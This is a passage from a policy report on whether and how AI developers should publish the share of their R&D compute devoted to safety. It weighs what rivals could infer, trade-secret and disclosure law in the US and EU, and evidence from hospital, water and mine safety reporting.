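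The best-known objections to publishing or reporting safety information in general date from July 2025, when the European Commission asked developers to sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google signed, but warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could chill the development of models in Europe. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that went beyond the AI Act. It did not mention secrets in its statement. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise of appropriate resources for managing systemic risk, and called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation."

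None of these companies was responding to a request for a safety share. Google's objection might apply to such a request, depending on how the law defines a trade secret, but Google has not made that argument.

Anthropic's most specific objection to disclosure concerns evidence about how fast its research is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic had published a safety share in September, but in November it considered other facts about its research too useful to rivals to disclose. Whether a safety share could also become useful to rivals depends mostly on what they could calculate from it.

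### How much one share reveals

The published share is the compute a developer uses for safety divided by all its R&D compute, including safety. A share of 6% could mean 6,000 chips out of 100,000 or 60,000 out of a million. A rival that knows neither the safety compute nor the total learns only their ratio.

Outsiders have some idea of the totals. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter that includes the week in July. That is about $770 million a week. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filed accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of compute spending. If the other 62–73% had all gone to R&D, R&D would have cost about $480–560 million a week and safety about $30 million. This estimate is crude because some of that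 compute must have sat idle or served non-paying users, so the safety figure may be lower.

The estimate uses a known total to infer an unknown safety budget. A rival that makes it learns roughly what Anthropic spends on safety, but nothing new about the rest of its research. To work out *R* instead, the rival would also need the developer's safety chip-hours.

Publishing the full division of compute would reveal more than publishing the safety share, because a rival that could estimate the compute used in any one category could work out the total. The invented company in Dean and Larsen uses 21% of its compute to serve customers and 68% for R&D. Suppose a rival estimates from the company's traffic that serving those customers takes the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The rival can then calculate that the company uses the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s in total, including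 about 970,000 for R&D. These figures depend on how well the rival estimates traffic, but rivals run similar services and can probably do so reasonably well.

How much a developer could lose by disclosing also depends on what outsiders already know. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates five American developers' computing power from company disclosures, press reports, power capacity and spending. It describes many of the estimates as substantially uncertain, especially those for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google rents much of its compute to other firms or uses it for other purposes, so its total is a poor guide to what DeepMind has. Rivals would therefore learn more from an absolute figure from DeepMind than from the same figure from Anthropic, whose spending is already in its accounts. They would learn less from a bare percentage from DeepMind, since they'd have no reliable total to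 multiply it by.

### How much a series reveals

Rivals can learn about changes from repeated figures even if they never learn the totals. Suppose a developer reports that safety used 6% of its R&D compute one month and 4% the next, and a rival is confident that the developer's safety compute has not changed. Total R&D compute must then have grown by a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. If R&D used 100 units before, it now uses 150, and everything other than safety has gone from 94 to 144. That could mean a large training run has begun.

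The weak point is the assumption about safety compute. Several other changes would produce the same fall:

| What happened | Safety compute | All R&D compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| A training run begins | 6 | 150 | 4% |
| The developer cuts safety work | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Both grow, but safety grows more slowly | 12 | 300 | 4% |
| The developer stops counting 2 units as safety | 4 | 100 | 4% |

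In the last row, work has been reclassified but nobody has changed what they are working on. Developers could easily do this while there is no standard line between safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. Such a definition would make the figures more useful to the public, but rivals would also learn slightly more from them because they could rule out reclassification as an explanation for a change.

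Ordinary growth in R&D compute can also lower the share that goes to safety, which makes a drop harder to interpret. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. If R&D compute grows at that pace while safety compute stays flat, a safety share of 6% will drop to about 4.2% after three months, even without an unusual training run. A rival that saw a quarterly figure fall from 6% to 4% would therefore learn very little about training. Over two weeks, however, the same growth would lower the share only to about 5.7%, so a fall to 4% would stand out. The case against publication is strongest for figures released that often.

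Frequently published figures could also reveal when a developer moves existing chips from customers to a training run, which rivals can't easily see by other means. Satellite pictures and financial accounts may show that a developer has built or rented more chips, but they don't show this kind of move. Anthropic can make it because its compute is, in a phrase Gan quotes from the company, "a single, fungible pool."

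*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In this model, 50% more R&D compute with the same labor speeds up software progress by about 20%, since 1.5 to the power 0.45 is 1.2. A rival that learned of such an increase in compute might bring forward a release or training run of its own, but it would not learn how to train a better model.

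Regulators and the public have good reason to want some of the same information that a rival could learn from the series. Anyone who wants to know whether AI development is speeding up, or whether an agreed slowdown is working, needs to know how R&D compute is changing. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in R&D compute, and that this strengthens the case for rules that limit R&D compute.

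### Averages, rounding and delay

A developer can blur the signal by publishing less often. Suppose it uses 100 units of R&D compute a month, 6 of them for safety, and that a training run adds 50 units in July and another 50 in August. Ignoring other growth, the published shares would be:

| Figures cover | Share in an ordinary period | Share in the period with the run | Same, to the nearest whole percent |
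|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6% | 4% (July and August) | 4% |
| One quarter | 6% | 4.5% (July to September) | 5% (rounding up) |
| One year | 6% | 5.5% | 6% |

The monthly figures show when the run started and stopped. A rival that knew safety compute was steady could tell from the quarterly figure that R&D compute had risen by a third, but not whether the run was short and intense or longer and smaller. The rounded annual figure doesn't show the run. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, which would show more than any row in the table.

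Annual averages also hide changes in safety work during the year. Suppose two developers each double their R&D compute from the first half of the year to the second. One gives safety 12% in the first half and 3% in the second, and the other gives it 3% and then 7.5%. Both average 6% for the year. The first company's safety compute has halved even in absolute terms, which its staff and customers would surely want to know. But Gan's model implies that safety compute used early is worth more, because the knowledge it produces reduces all later risk. The annual average would hide both the first company's cut and its early lead over the second.

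Rounding limits what a rival can calculate. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, a reported 6% could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, and a reported 4% anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. Even if safety compute is constant, *R* could have grown by as little as 22% or as much as 86%. If the developer instead reported 6.0% and 4.0%, the range would narrow to 47% to 53%. Rounding to the nearest five points would turn both figures into 5% and hide the change.

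Rounding that hides detail from rivals also hides it from the public. Safety shares are small, so coarse rounding hides a lot of what people would want to monitor. A developer that reported whole percentages could cut safety's share from 6.4% to 5.6%, a reduction of an eighth, and report 6% both times. If it rounded to the nearest five points, it could cut the share from 7.4% to 2.6%, a reduction of almost two thirds, and report 5% both times.

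Delaying publication keeps a training run secret while the secret is most valuable, but rivals eventually get the full history and can still use it to judge how efficiently the developer trains. A developer worried about revealing its efficiency would do better to round its figures. Delay also makes figures stale quickly in this industry. If compute doubles every six months, a year-old share describes a company with a quarter of its current computing power. Anthropic's delay was about two months.

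OpenAI's pledge shows how much the timing of disclosure matters. An annual figure published with a one-year delay would first have appeared in July 2025, 14 months after OpenAI dissolved the team. A quarterly figure published with a three-month delay would first have appeared around the end of 2023, while the team still existed and its leaders could have cited it. If Kahn's sources were right that the team got nothing close to 20%, even a figure rounded to the nearest five percentage points would have shown the shortfall.

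OpenAI could also have reported progress as a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is how it worded the pledge. Because that total is fixed, the reported share would have changed only with the safety work, and rivals could not have used it to detect a training run. However, the public could not have seen from it whether safety was keeping up with the rest of the company's work.

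## Whether the law would protect safety figures as trade secrets

A developer that did not want to publish its safety share could claim that the figure is a trade secret. The claim would probably fail for a yearly percentage, but it would have a better chance for a compute total and a good chance for a project-by-project breakdown. In the United States, trade-secret status does not by itself determine whether a figure becomes public. A legislature can often require companies to publish trade secrets if it has never promised to keep them secret, and officials can sometimes withhold figures that are not trade secrets.

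### Applying the test to three kinds of figure

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it secret, for instance by limiting who can see it, and the information is commercially valuable because it is secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act adds that the value must come from keeping the information from someone who could profit by disclosing or using it. A figure that is worth hiding only because it is embarrassing therefore probably doesn't qualify. A developer that disclosed a safety share of 1% might lose customers and recruits, but because they disapproved of the number, not because a rival had used it.

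A yearly safety share can easily meet the first condition, secrecy, since most developers have never published one. The second condition, that the secrecy has commercial value, is harder to meet because a rival can do little with one annual percentage. The developer would have to explain what a rival would do differently on learning that the share was 6% rather than 9%. Anthropic's release of its own figure leaves other developers' figures secret, but makes it harder for them to argue that such a figure is worth much. A developer would have a stronger claim for a monthly series reported to one decimal place.

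Whether the law would protect an absolute total depends on the developer. Anthropic's compute spending is no longer secret, because it is in the company's accounts. Outsiders can only roughly estimate Google DeepMind's total, so the company could more plausibly claim that rivals would profit from knowing it, although the figure would lose value as it aged. A figure that is harmless on its own can also become a plausible trade secret when combined with what the developer has already published. For example, if the share of chip-hours spent on safety is public, disclosing the number of safety chip-hours would let rivals calculate the developer's total.

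A project-by-project breakdown has the strongest claim to trade secret protection. Hattingh's examples of possible AI trade secrets include research ideas, knowledge of what does not work and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability. A breakdown could reveal all of these. If the chips assigned to one interpretability method rose tenfold in a quarter, rivals would know which method to try. Some entries would still be hard to defend as secrets, such as one for testing whether models help with bioweapons, because every large developer is known to do this testing.

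| Figure | Is it secret? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly safety share | Usually | Barely, since a rival learns only a ratio | Weak |
| Compute or spending total | Not if it is in public accounts | Somewhat, and less as it ages | Moderate for some developers |
| Project-by-project breakdown | Almost always | Yes, since it shows research directions and dead ends | Strong for most lines |

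No court appears to have ruled on a safety figure of any of these kinds, so the last column is a prediction.

### When forced publication is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on how this applies to trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before they could sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. In 1978 Congress let the EPA release most such data to the public and use it to judge rivals' applications, and Monsanto sued.

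The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep its data secret. The answer depended on what the law said when Monsanto handed the data over:

| Date of submission | What the law said then | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about releasing safety data | No |
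| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA may not publish data that qualify as trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as trade secrets and they qualified |
| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA may publish most safety data | No |

The first row is perhaps surprising, because a criminal statute already punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authorization. But the Court did not treat that statute as a promise of confidentiality to companies. Pesticides had long worried the public and attracted regulation, so Monsanto should have known that the government might one day publish its data. A frontier developer is in a similar position today, though regulation of its industry is much newer.

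The Court did not stop the EPA from publishing even the data from the middle period. It reversed a lower court's order blocking the law, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation. (Hattingh writes, incorrectly, that the Court struck down part of the law.) Compensation for publishing a yearly safety share would probably be small, since a rival would have paid little for the secret.

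The third row matters most for a new publication rule, but it doesn't fit AI perfectly. The Court reasoned that a company gives up its secrecy voluntarily when it knows the terms and submits data anyway in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide. AI developers mostly don't need a license to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It distinguished pesticides as hazardous. Whether frontier models would count as hazardous products, like pesticides, or ordinary ones, like raisins, is an open legal question. A legislature could avoid it by making publication a condition of a benefit, such as the protection from some kinds of liability that Hattingh suggests.

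### Why a promise of secrecy is hard to take back

Suppose a law passed in 2027 requires developers to file detailed compute reports every quarter and promises to keep them secret forever. If the legislature changes its mind in 2030, it can require publication of new reports with little risk, because developers will know the terms when they file. But if the reports from 2027 to 2029 contain trade secrets, publishing them would break an explicit promise, and the government might have to pay the developers. The public would need those earlier reports to see whether safety work had kept up with growth.

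The legislature could avoid the problem by promising secrecy only for a limited time. If the 2027 law kept reports secret for two years and then required their publication, no developer could reasonably expect permanent secrecy.

California has already come close to promising developers confidentiality. SB 53 exempts the risk summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services from the state's public-records law. A developer would surely cite this exemption, but it is weaker than the guarantee Monsanto had, because it lets officials refuse a request without forbidding them to publish.

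In at least one case, a company won without any promise of secrecy. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if doing so could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, invalidated that law. As Hattingh describes the decision, the court found that Philip Morris had a reasonable expectation of secrecy because American law had historically let tobacco companies keep this information secret. On that reasoning, a long custom of secrecy can create the same expectation as a promise. Hattingh worries that AI laws with unlimited rights to withhold trade secrets will establish such a custom.

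But the tobacco case is a poor match for a safety share. A rival could use a full ingredient list to copy a cigarette, and the companies had guarded their lists for decades. Developers have only recently begun to calculate safety shares, and one has published its figure.

The decision also doesn't bind courts in California, where the largest American developers are based. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has been more willing to allow publication. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected the drug industry's challenge to Oregon's price-reporting law, which lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The industry challenged the law as a whole, so a company could still object to the publication of a particular secret.

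### Figures already in government files

If a developer files a figure with a federal agency such as CAISI, anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can refuse under the act's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information." The second category matters more for a safety share because it doesn't require the information to be valuable.

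Until 2019, many courts allowed agencies to withhold confidential commercial information only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, a case in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required. Under this test, a developer that had never published the share of its resources spent on safety would not have to show that a rival could use the figure.

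The figure must still be commercial or financial, and that condition decided the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). The Center, a nonprofit news organization, had requested reports in which federal contractors gave their number of employees in each of ten job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected.

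The court examined five of those contractors as test cases. One was Allied Universal, the country's largest provider of security guards, which sells its service by the hour. Allied argued that its number of guards showed how many hours it could supply. The court replied that the number of hours also depended on schedules and other facts that the reports left out. It held that information is commercial if companies make it to be sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Headcounts had only an "attenuated connection" to any of that, and several years of headcounts did not make it more direct.

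The government did not appeal further, although the law firm Littler thought the court had arguably got the law wrong. On February 11, 2026, the government released 19 reports from the five test companies and scheduled the rest for February 25, according to *OFCCP Releases EEO-1 Reports after Court Decision* (Colosimo, 2026).

The reasoning applies well to safety staffing because the size of an alignment team is even less closely related to a developer's sales than the number of guards is to Allied's. The developer could argue that a series of such numbers reveals its strategy, but the court rejected a similar argument about trends over time.

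The ruling applies less clearly to money and computing power. The Labor Department never argued that headcounts were "financial" information, and a safety budget plausibly is. The Ninth Circuit listed inventories, supply chains and profits as examples of commercial information. A developer's total compute resembles an inventory, since it limits how many customers the company can serve. The share of R&D compute used for safety falls somewhere between total compute and a headcount. The decision also rested on the evidence in that case, and another agency might present stronger evidence. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the decision.

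Records requests are also slow. The Center made its first request in 2019, according to the Labor Department's *Notice of Ninth Circuit Court Ruling Impacting Disclosure of EEO-1Type 2 Reports*. Much of the data was six to ten years old by the time it was released, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). A law that sets a publication date would be a much better way to get timely figures.

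### xAI's challenge to a publication law

The closest test of such a law for AI developers is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the datasets and how many data points they contain. xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it took xAI's trade secrets, compelled the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment and was too vague.

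Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026, to block the law while the case proceeds. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. For example, xAI had never alleged that it used unique datasets or an unusual method of cleaning them, and it conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bernal wrote that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

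A developer objecting to a safety-share rule would likewise have to say specifically what a rival could do with its figure. It would also face awkward comparisons with companies that had already published theirs. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* makes this point about training data, where OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

xAI did better on compelled speech. How hard a court looks at a disclosure rule depends on the kind of speech it compels. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling public interest and a rule closely tailored to it, and few laws survive it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to commercial speech, the state needs only a substantial interest and a rule that advances it without going further than necessary. Rules that require purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product can get a still easier test.

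Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help people choose between AI products. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an order blocking the law. It remained unclear whether California had demanded more than it needed to.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force, as reported by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI contends that even a partial list of its sources could tip off rivals about what data to collect. It also says California's only stated interest is "consumer curiosity," according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answers that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that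 xAI has not named a secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute's summary of its brief to the court, argues that courts should apply relaxed review to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

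California's argument about consumer choice would be weaker for a safety share, because training data shape the product a customer uses, while a safety share describes how a whole company divides its resources. A state would need to explain how the figure helps people choose a product, or persuade a court that informing the public about catastrophic risk is reason enough to require disclosure. Developers could also argue that the definition of safety work is controversial. A similar argument helped the social network X in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law requiring platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

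A count of chip-hours under a fixed definition, however, looks more like an ordinary fact. States have an encouraging parallel in climate law. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit has let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but has temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A developer's own compute use resembles the figures California can require more than those the court blocked. A confidential filing would probably be safer still, because Bernal's order distinguished reports to the government from statements that a law forces companies to make directly to the public.

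### European confidentiality and access to documents

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret in nearly the same way as American law, so the same kinds of figure would probably qualify. The directive protects companies against people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets, but it expressly allows EU and national laws that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. A new EU law could therefore require developers to publish safety shares even if some of them were trade secrets.

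Without such a law, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information in any figure that reaches the AI Office. Confidential business information is the broader term and might well include a safety share. Article 78 makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the directive, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing, among others. Article 78 doesn't give the AI Office a general power to publish a secret because the public would benefit.

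Members of the public can still ask for the document. Under a 2001 regulation on access to EU documents, the Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission must release any part that the exceptions do not cover, so it could black out a project breakdown and leave the safety share visible.

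A company that opposes disclosure has to explain specifically how it would be harmed. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the release of a report on a clinical trial because the drug company had not explained how releasing particular passages would harm it. A developer trying to keep an annual percentage secret could struggle to do this too. But EU courts let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential in some kinds of investigation, such as merger reviews, and the Commission might claim the same presumption for inquiries under the AI Act.

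If the Commission establishes harm, the requester has to show an overriding public interest, and a general appeal to transparency usually fails. EU law treats that interest as given for information about emissions into the environment, but has no such rule for AI safety. A requester could point to OpenAI's unverified pledge or to a sudden fall in a developer's safety work, but often couldn't know about the fall without seeing the requested figure.

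### Redaction rights and how to limit them

Most American proposals avoid direct conflict with trade-secret law by letting developers redact what they publish. Hattingh criticized this approach in September 2025, when California, New York, Illinois and Michigan were considering bills that would make developers publish their safety protocols. Each bill let developers remove trade secrets even if the public could no longer understand what remained. Because the definition of a trade secret is so broad, a company could remove material that might not qualify, knowing that nobody was likely to challenge the claim.

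Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception and a procedure for contesting redactions. The exception would bar developers from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Under the procedure, the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side and considering other ways to inform the public. The developer would then publish the corrected version. Hattingh considers the exception more important because it would also put developers on notice not to expect permanent secrecy, and that notice could defeat a later takings claim.

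California enacted SB 53 later that month without either remedy. The law lets developers redact what is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general could perhaps sue over a plainly unnecessary redaction, but the law sets out no process for reviewing redactions. New York's law, which legislators amended to resemble California's, and the Illinois law also appear to lack a public-interest exception. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge disputed trade secrets.

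Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* takes an approach similar to California's but would let developers redact "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets, with a brief justification. A developer could much more easily classify its safety share as confidential business information than as a trade secret.

The best reply to Hattingh comes from the Institute for Law & AI, where Hattingh was a summer fellow in 2025. The institute acknowledges that redaction provisions may undercut transparency, but calls them a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims. A company that can withhold its real secrets has less to sue over, and the public may learn more from a narrower law that survives in court than from a stronger one that a judge blocks.

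That reply is persuasive for safety protocols, which can run to dozens of pages and mix real technical secrets with much harmless material. It is less persuasive for a yearly safety share, because the takings claim is weak and the share is a single number, so redacting it leaves nothing to publish. Hattingh's proposal allows a legislature to list items that developers must always disclose and items they may always withhold. The annual share could go on the first list and the project breakdown on the second, while the attorney general judges compute totals case by case.

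## Studies that compare public with private reporting

A legislature may well be able to make developers publish their safety shares, but doing so would have little point if a confidential filing changed their behavior just as much. Nobody has compared the two channels for AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of hospitals, water suppliers, mines and other workplaces. In most of these studies, organizations did more about a problem when more people saw the same kind of data on it.

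Almost all of this evidence concerns outcomes, such as deaths and broken rules, whereas safety resources are an input that a developer hopes will produce a good outcome.

### Public, private and no reports in Wisconsin

The Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buy health care together, published ratings of 24 local hospitals in 2001 under the name *QualityCounts*. The ratings covered deaths and complications in surgery, cardiac care, maternity care and other areas, and listed the best hospitals first. The Alliance put copies in the Madison newspaper, and its member employers sent them to workers' homes.

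Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used these ratings to compare three audiences. They randomly split Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals into a group that received a private report on its own performance and a group that received nothing. After dropping seven hospitals with inadequate data, they surveyed the remaining 115 about nine months later. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, then checked hospital records to see whether care had improved after two years. The first three rows below come from the survey and the last two from the records:

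| Measure | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics still "worse than expected" after two years | 1 of 8 | Two thirds of 15 | Almost two thirds of 12 |
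| Average improvement in obstetrics score, leaving out one large hospital | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Bleeding after delivery was a major cause of low scores. The third row shows that only 4 of the 15 low-scoring hospitals with private reports were working to reduce it, compared with 7 of the 8 with public reports, even though the hospitals with private reports knew about their own poor results just as well.

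The survey has two weaknesses. Hospitals described their own activities, and those under public pressure had a reason to exaggerate. Also, the public group consisted of the hospitals in the Alliance's area rather than a random selection, and the Alliance may already have made them more attentive to quality.

The two-year records avoid the problem of exaggeration, but their results are less uniform. Among hospitals that started with low obstetrics scores, those in the public group were significantly more likely to have improved than those in the other two groups (fourth row). Hibbard and colleagues also compared average improvement across all the hospitals, adjusting for hospital size and the reliability of the scores. The public and private groups improved about equally, and both improved more than the hospitals with no report. The public group improved more than the private group only when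 the analysis left out one large regional hospital that had got worse (last row), and excluding an unfavorable case after seeing the results is a weak basis for a conclusion. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that publicity leads low scorers to improve, though only eight of them were in the public group, and less certain evidence that it does more than private feedback for hospitals in general.

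An analysis of 2,234 hospital stays found that patients did not shift toward better-rated hospitals, perhaps because most local doctors practiced at only one hospital, so switching hospitals would have meant switching doctors. But two years later, people who had come across the ratings still had a more accurate idea of which hospitals were good. Hibbard and colleagues conclude that hospitals were protecting their reputations rather than their market share.

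### The Ontario trial

A larger experiment in Canada had less encouraging results. Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, randomly assigned 86 hospital organizations in Ontario to early or delayed publication of how well they treated heart attacks and heart failure. The early group's results were released at a press conference in January 2004 and reached an estimated 12 million Canadians through television, radio and newspapers. The delayed group's results went online in September 2005 without publicity. Between the two releases, nurses employed by the researchers reviewed patients' charts to see whether care had changed.

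The trial's two main measures were an average across 12 recommended steps in treating heart attacks, such as giving aspirin within six hours of arrival, and an average across 6 steps in treating heart failure. The early group improved more than the delayed group, by 1.5 percentage points on the first measure and 0.6 on the second, but both differences could easily be due to chance. A modest benefit is still possible, because the margins of error extend to gains of about 5 points.

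However, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, after adjusting for each group's starting rate. That is a large difference when about one patient in nine or ten dies, but it only just reached statistical significance and was one of many secondary results. It may be real, since 73% of early hospitals said they had started improving heart-attack care in response to the published results, compared with 47% of delayed hospitals. Tu and colleagues suggest that many different local changes could have saved lives without changing the average for any single step of care very much.

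The trial doesn't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information, though it is often taken as a test of publicity. The early hospitals received their own data and saw it in the news, while the delayed hospitals had neither during the period being compared. If publicity adds anything to private feedback, this comparison should have shown a bigger gap than a comparison of public with private reports would, so its main result is rather discouraging.

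Several differences between the studies could explain why public reporting looks more effective in Wisconsin. In Ontario, the delayed hospitals could still follow the news, and some started improving before their own results arrived, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The published Ontario data were between almost three and almost five years old, so a hospital could plausibly say it had already fixed the problem. Follow-up there began only three months after the press conference. The Ontario researchers also averaged over all hospitals, whereas the clearest effects in Wisconsin were among hospitals with bad scores in one area. In both studies, hospitals reported more improvement projects when their results were made public.

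Another difference is that the Ontario researchers published how often hospitals took the recommended steps, but not each hospital's death rate. This matters for safety resources because those steps are closer to inputs than deaths are, and they are the measures that barely changed.

### A new audience for official records

The hospitals in both experiments may have received information that was new to them. A developer already knows its own safety share, or can work it out, so the policy question is who else should see it. Studies of water suppliers, mines and other workplaces are closer to this situation because officials already had the data and somebody then shared it more widely.

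Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail it, while smaller ones can use less direct methods. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and compared larger and smaller suppliers before and after the rule. Mailing reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30–44%, and their more serious health violations by 40–57%.

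These suppliers already had to report every violation to the state. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a commentary on their study, Bennear and Olmstead therefore argued that compiling the reports taught suppliers nothing new. Customers also could not easily switch suppliers, because each supplier is a local monopoly. Bennear and Olmstead thought the most likely explanation was political pressure, or the expectation of it.

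In contrast, a later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), found that requiring suppliers to publish a report, for instance in a local newspaper, reduced health violations by about 33%, or roughly four a year for every hundred suppliers. The study examined 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001 and matched those that had to publish with similar small suppliers that only had to provide a report on request. The effect lasted through the four years observed. Evidence that mailing the report reduced violations further was mixed.

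Baker and colleagues found that suppliers did not consistently respond more strongly where customers were richer, better educated or more inclined to vote for environmental rules. Stronger responses in those places would be expected if customer pressure were responsible. The researchers now think it more likely that writing the report each year led suppliers to improve how they ran their plants. Suppliers already knew about their violations, but perhaps nobody senior had reviewed the whole year's violations together.

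That explanation would weaken the case for public disclosure by AI developers. If preparing the figure is what changes a company's behavior, a confidential filing that a chief executive must sign might work nearly as well. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers only had county-level data on customers, which is too coarse to show whether a particular town complained.

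The national result also has weaknesses. It disappears in one version of the analysis that excludes suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so larger suppliers may account for much of it. States failed to report about a quarter of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research by Bennear and others found that some Massachusetts suppliers chose when and how to take samples to avoid recording a violation. A fall in recorded violations could therefore partly reflect less detection.

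Mine safety reporting provides a purer test of the effect of prominence. Mine operators report safety problems to a federal regulator, which posts them on its website. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, have also had to include this information in their financial reports. *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) describes the SEC's rule, which also requires a separate filing whenever a company receives certain serious orders.

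A 2017 paper by Hans Christensen and three other accounting scholars compared mines owned by these companies with mines owned by others. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Investors' reactions seem to explain these declines. When a company reported a serious order in a financial filing as well as on the regulator's site, its share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more, and mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much. Labor productivity fell by 0.9%, which the researchers treat as a downside of the safety improvements.

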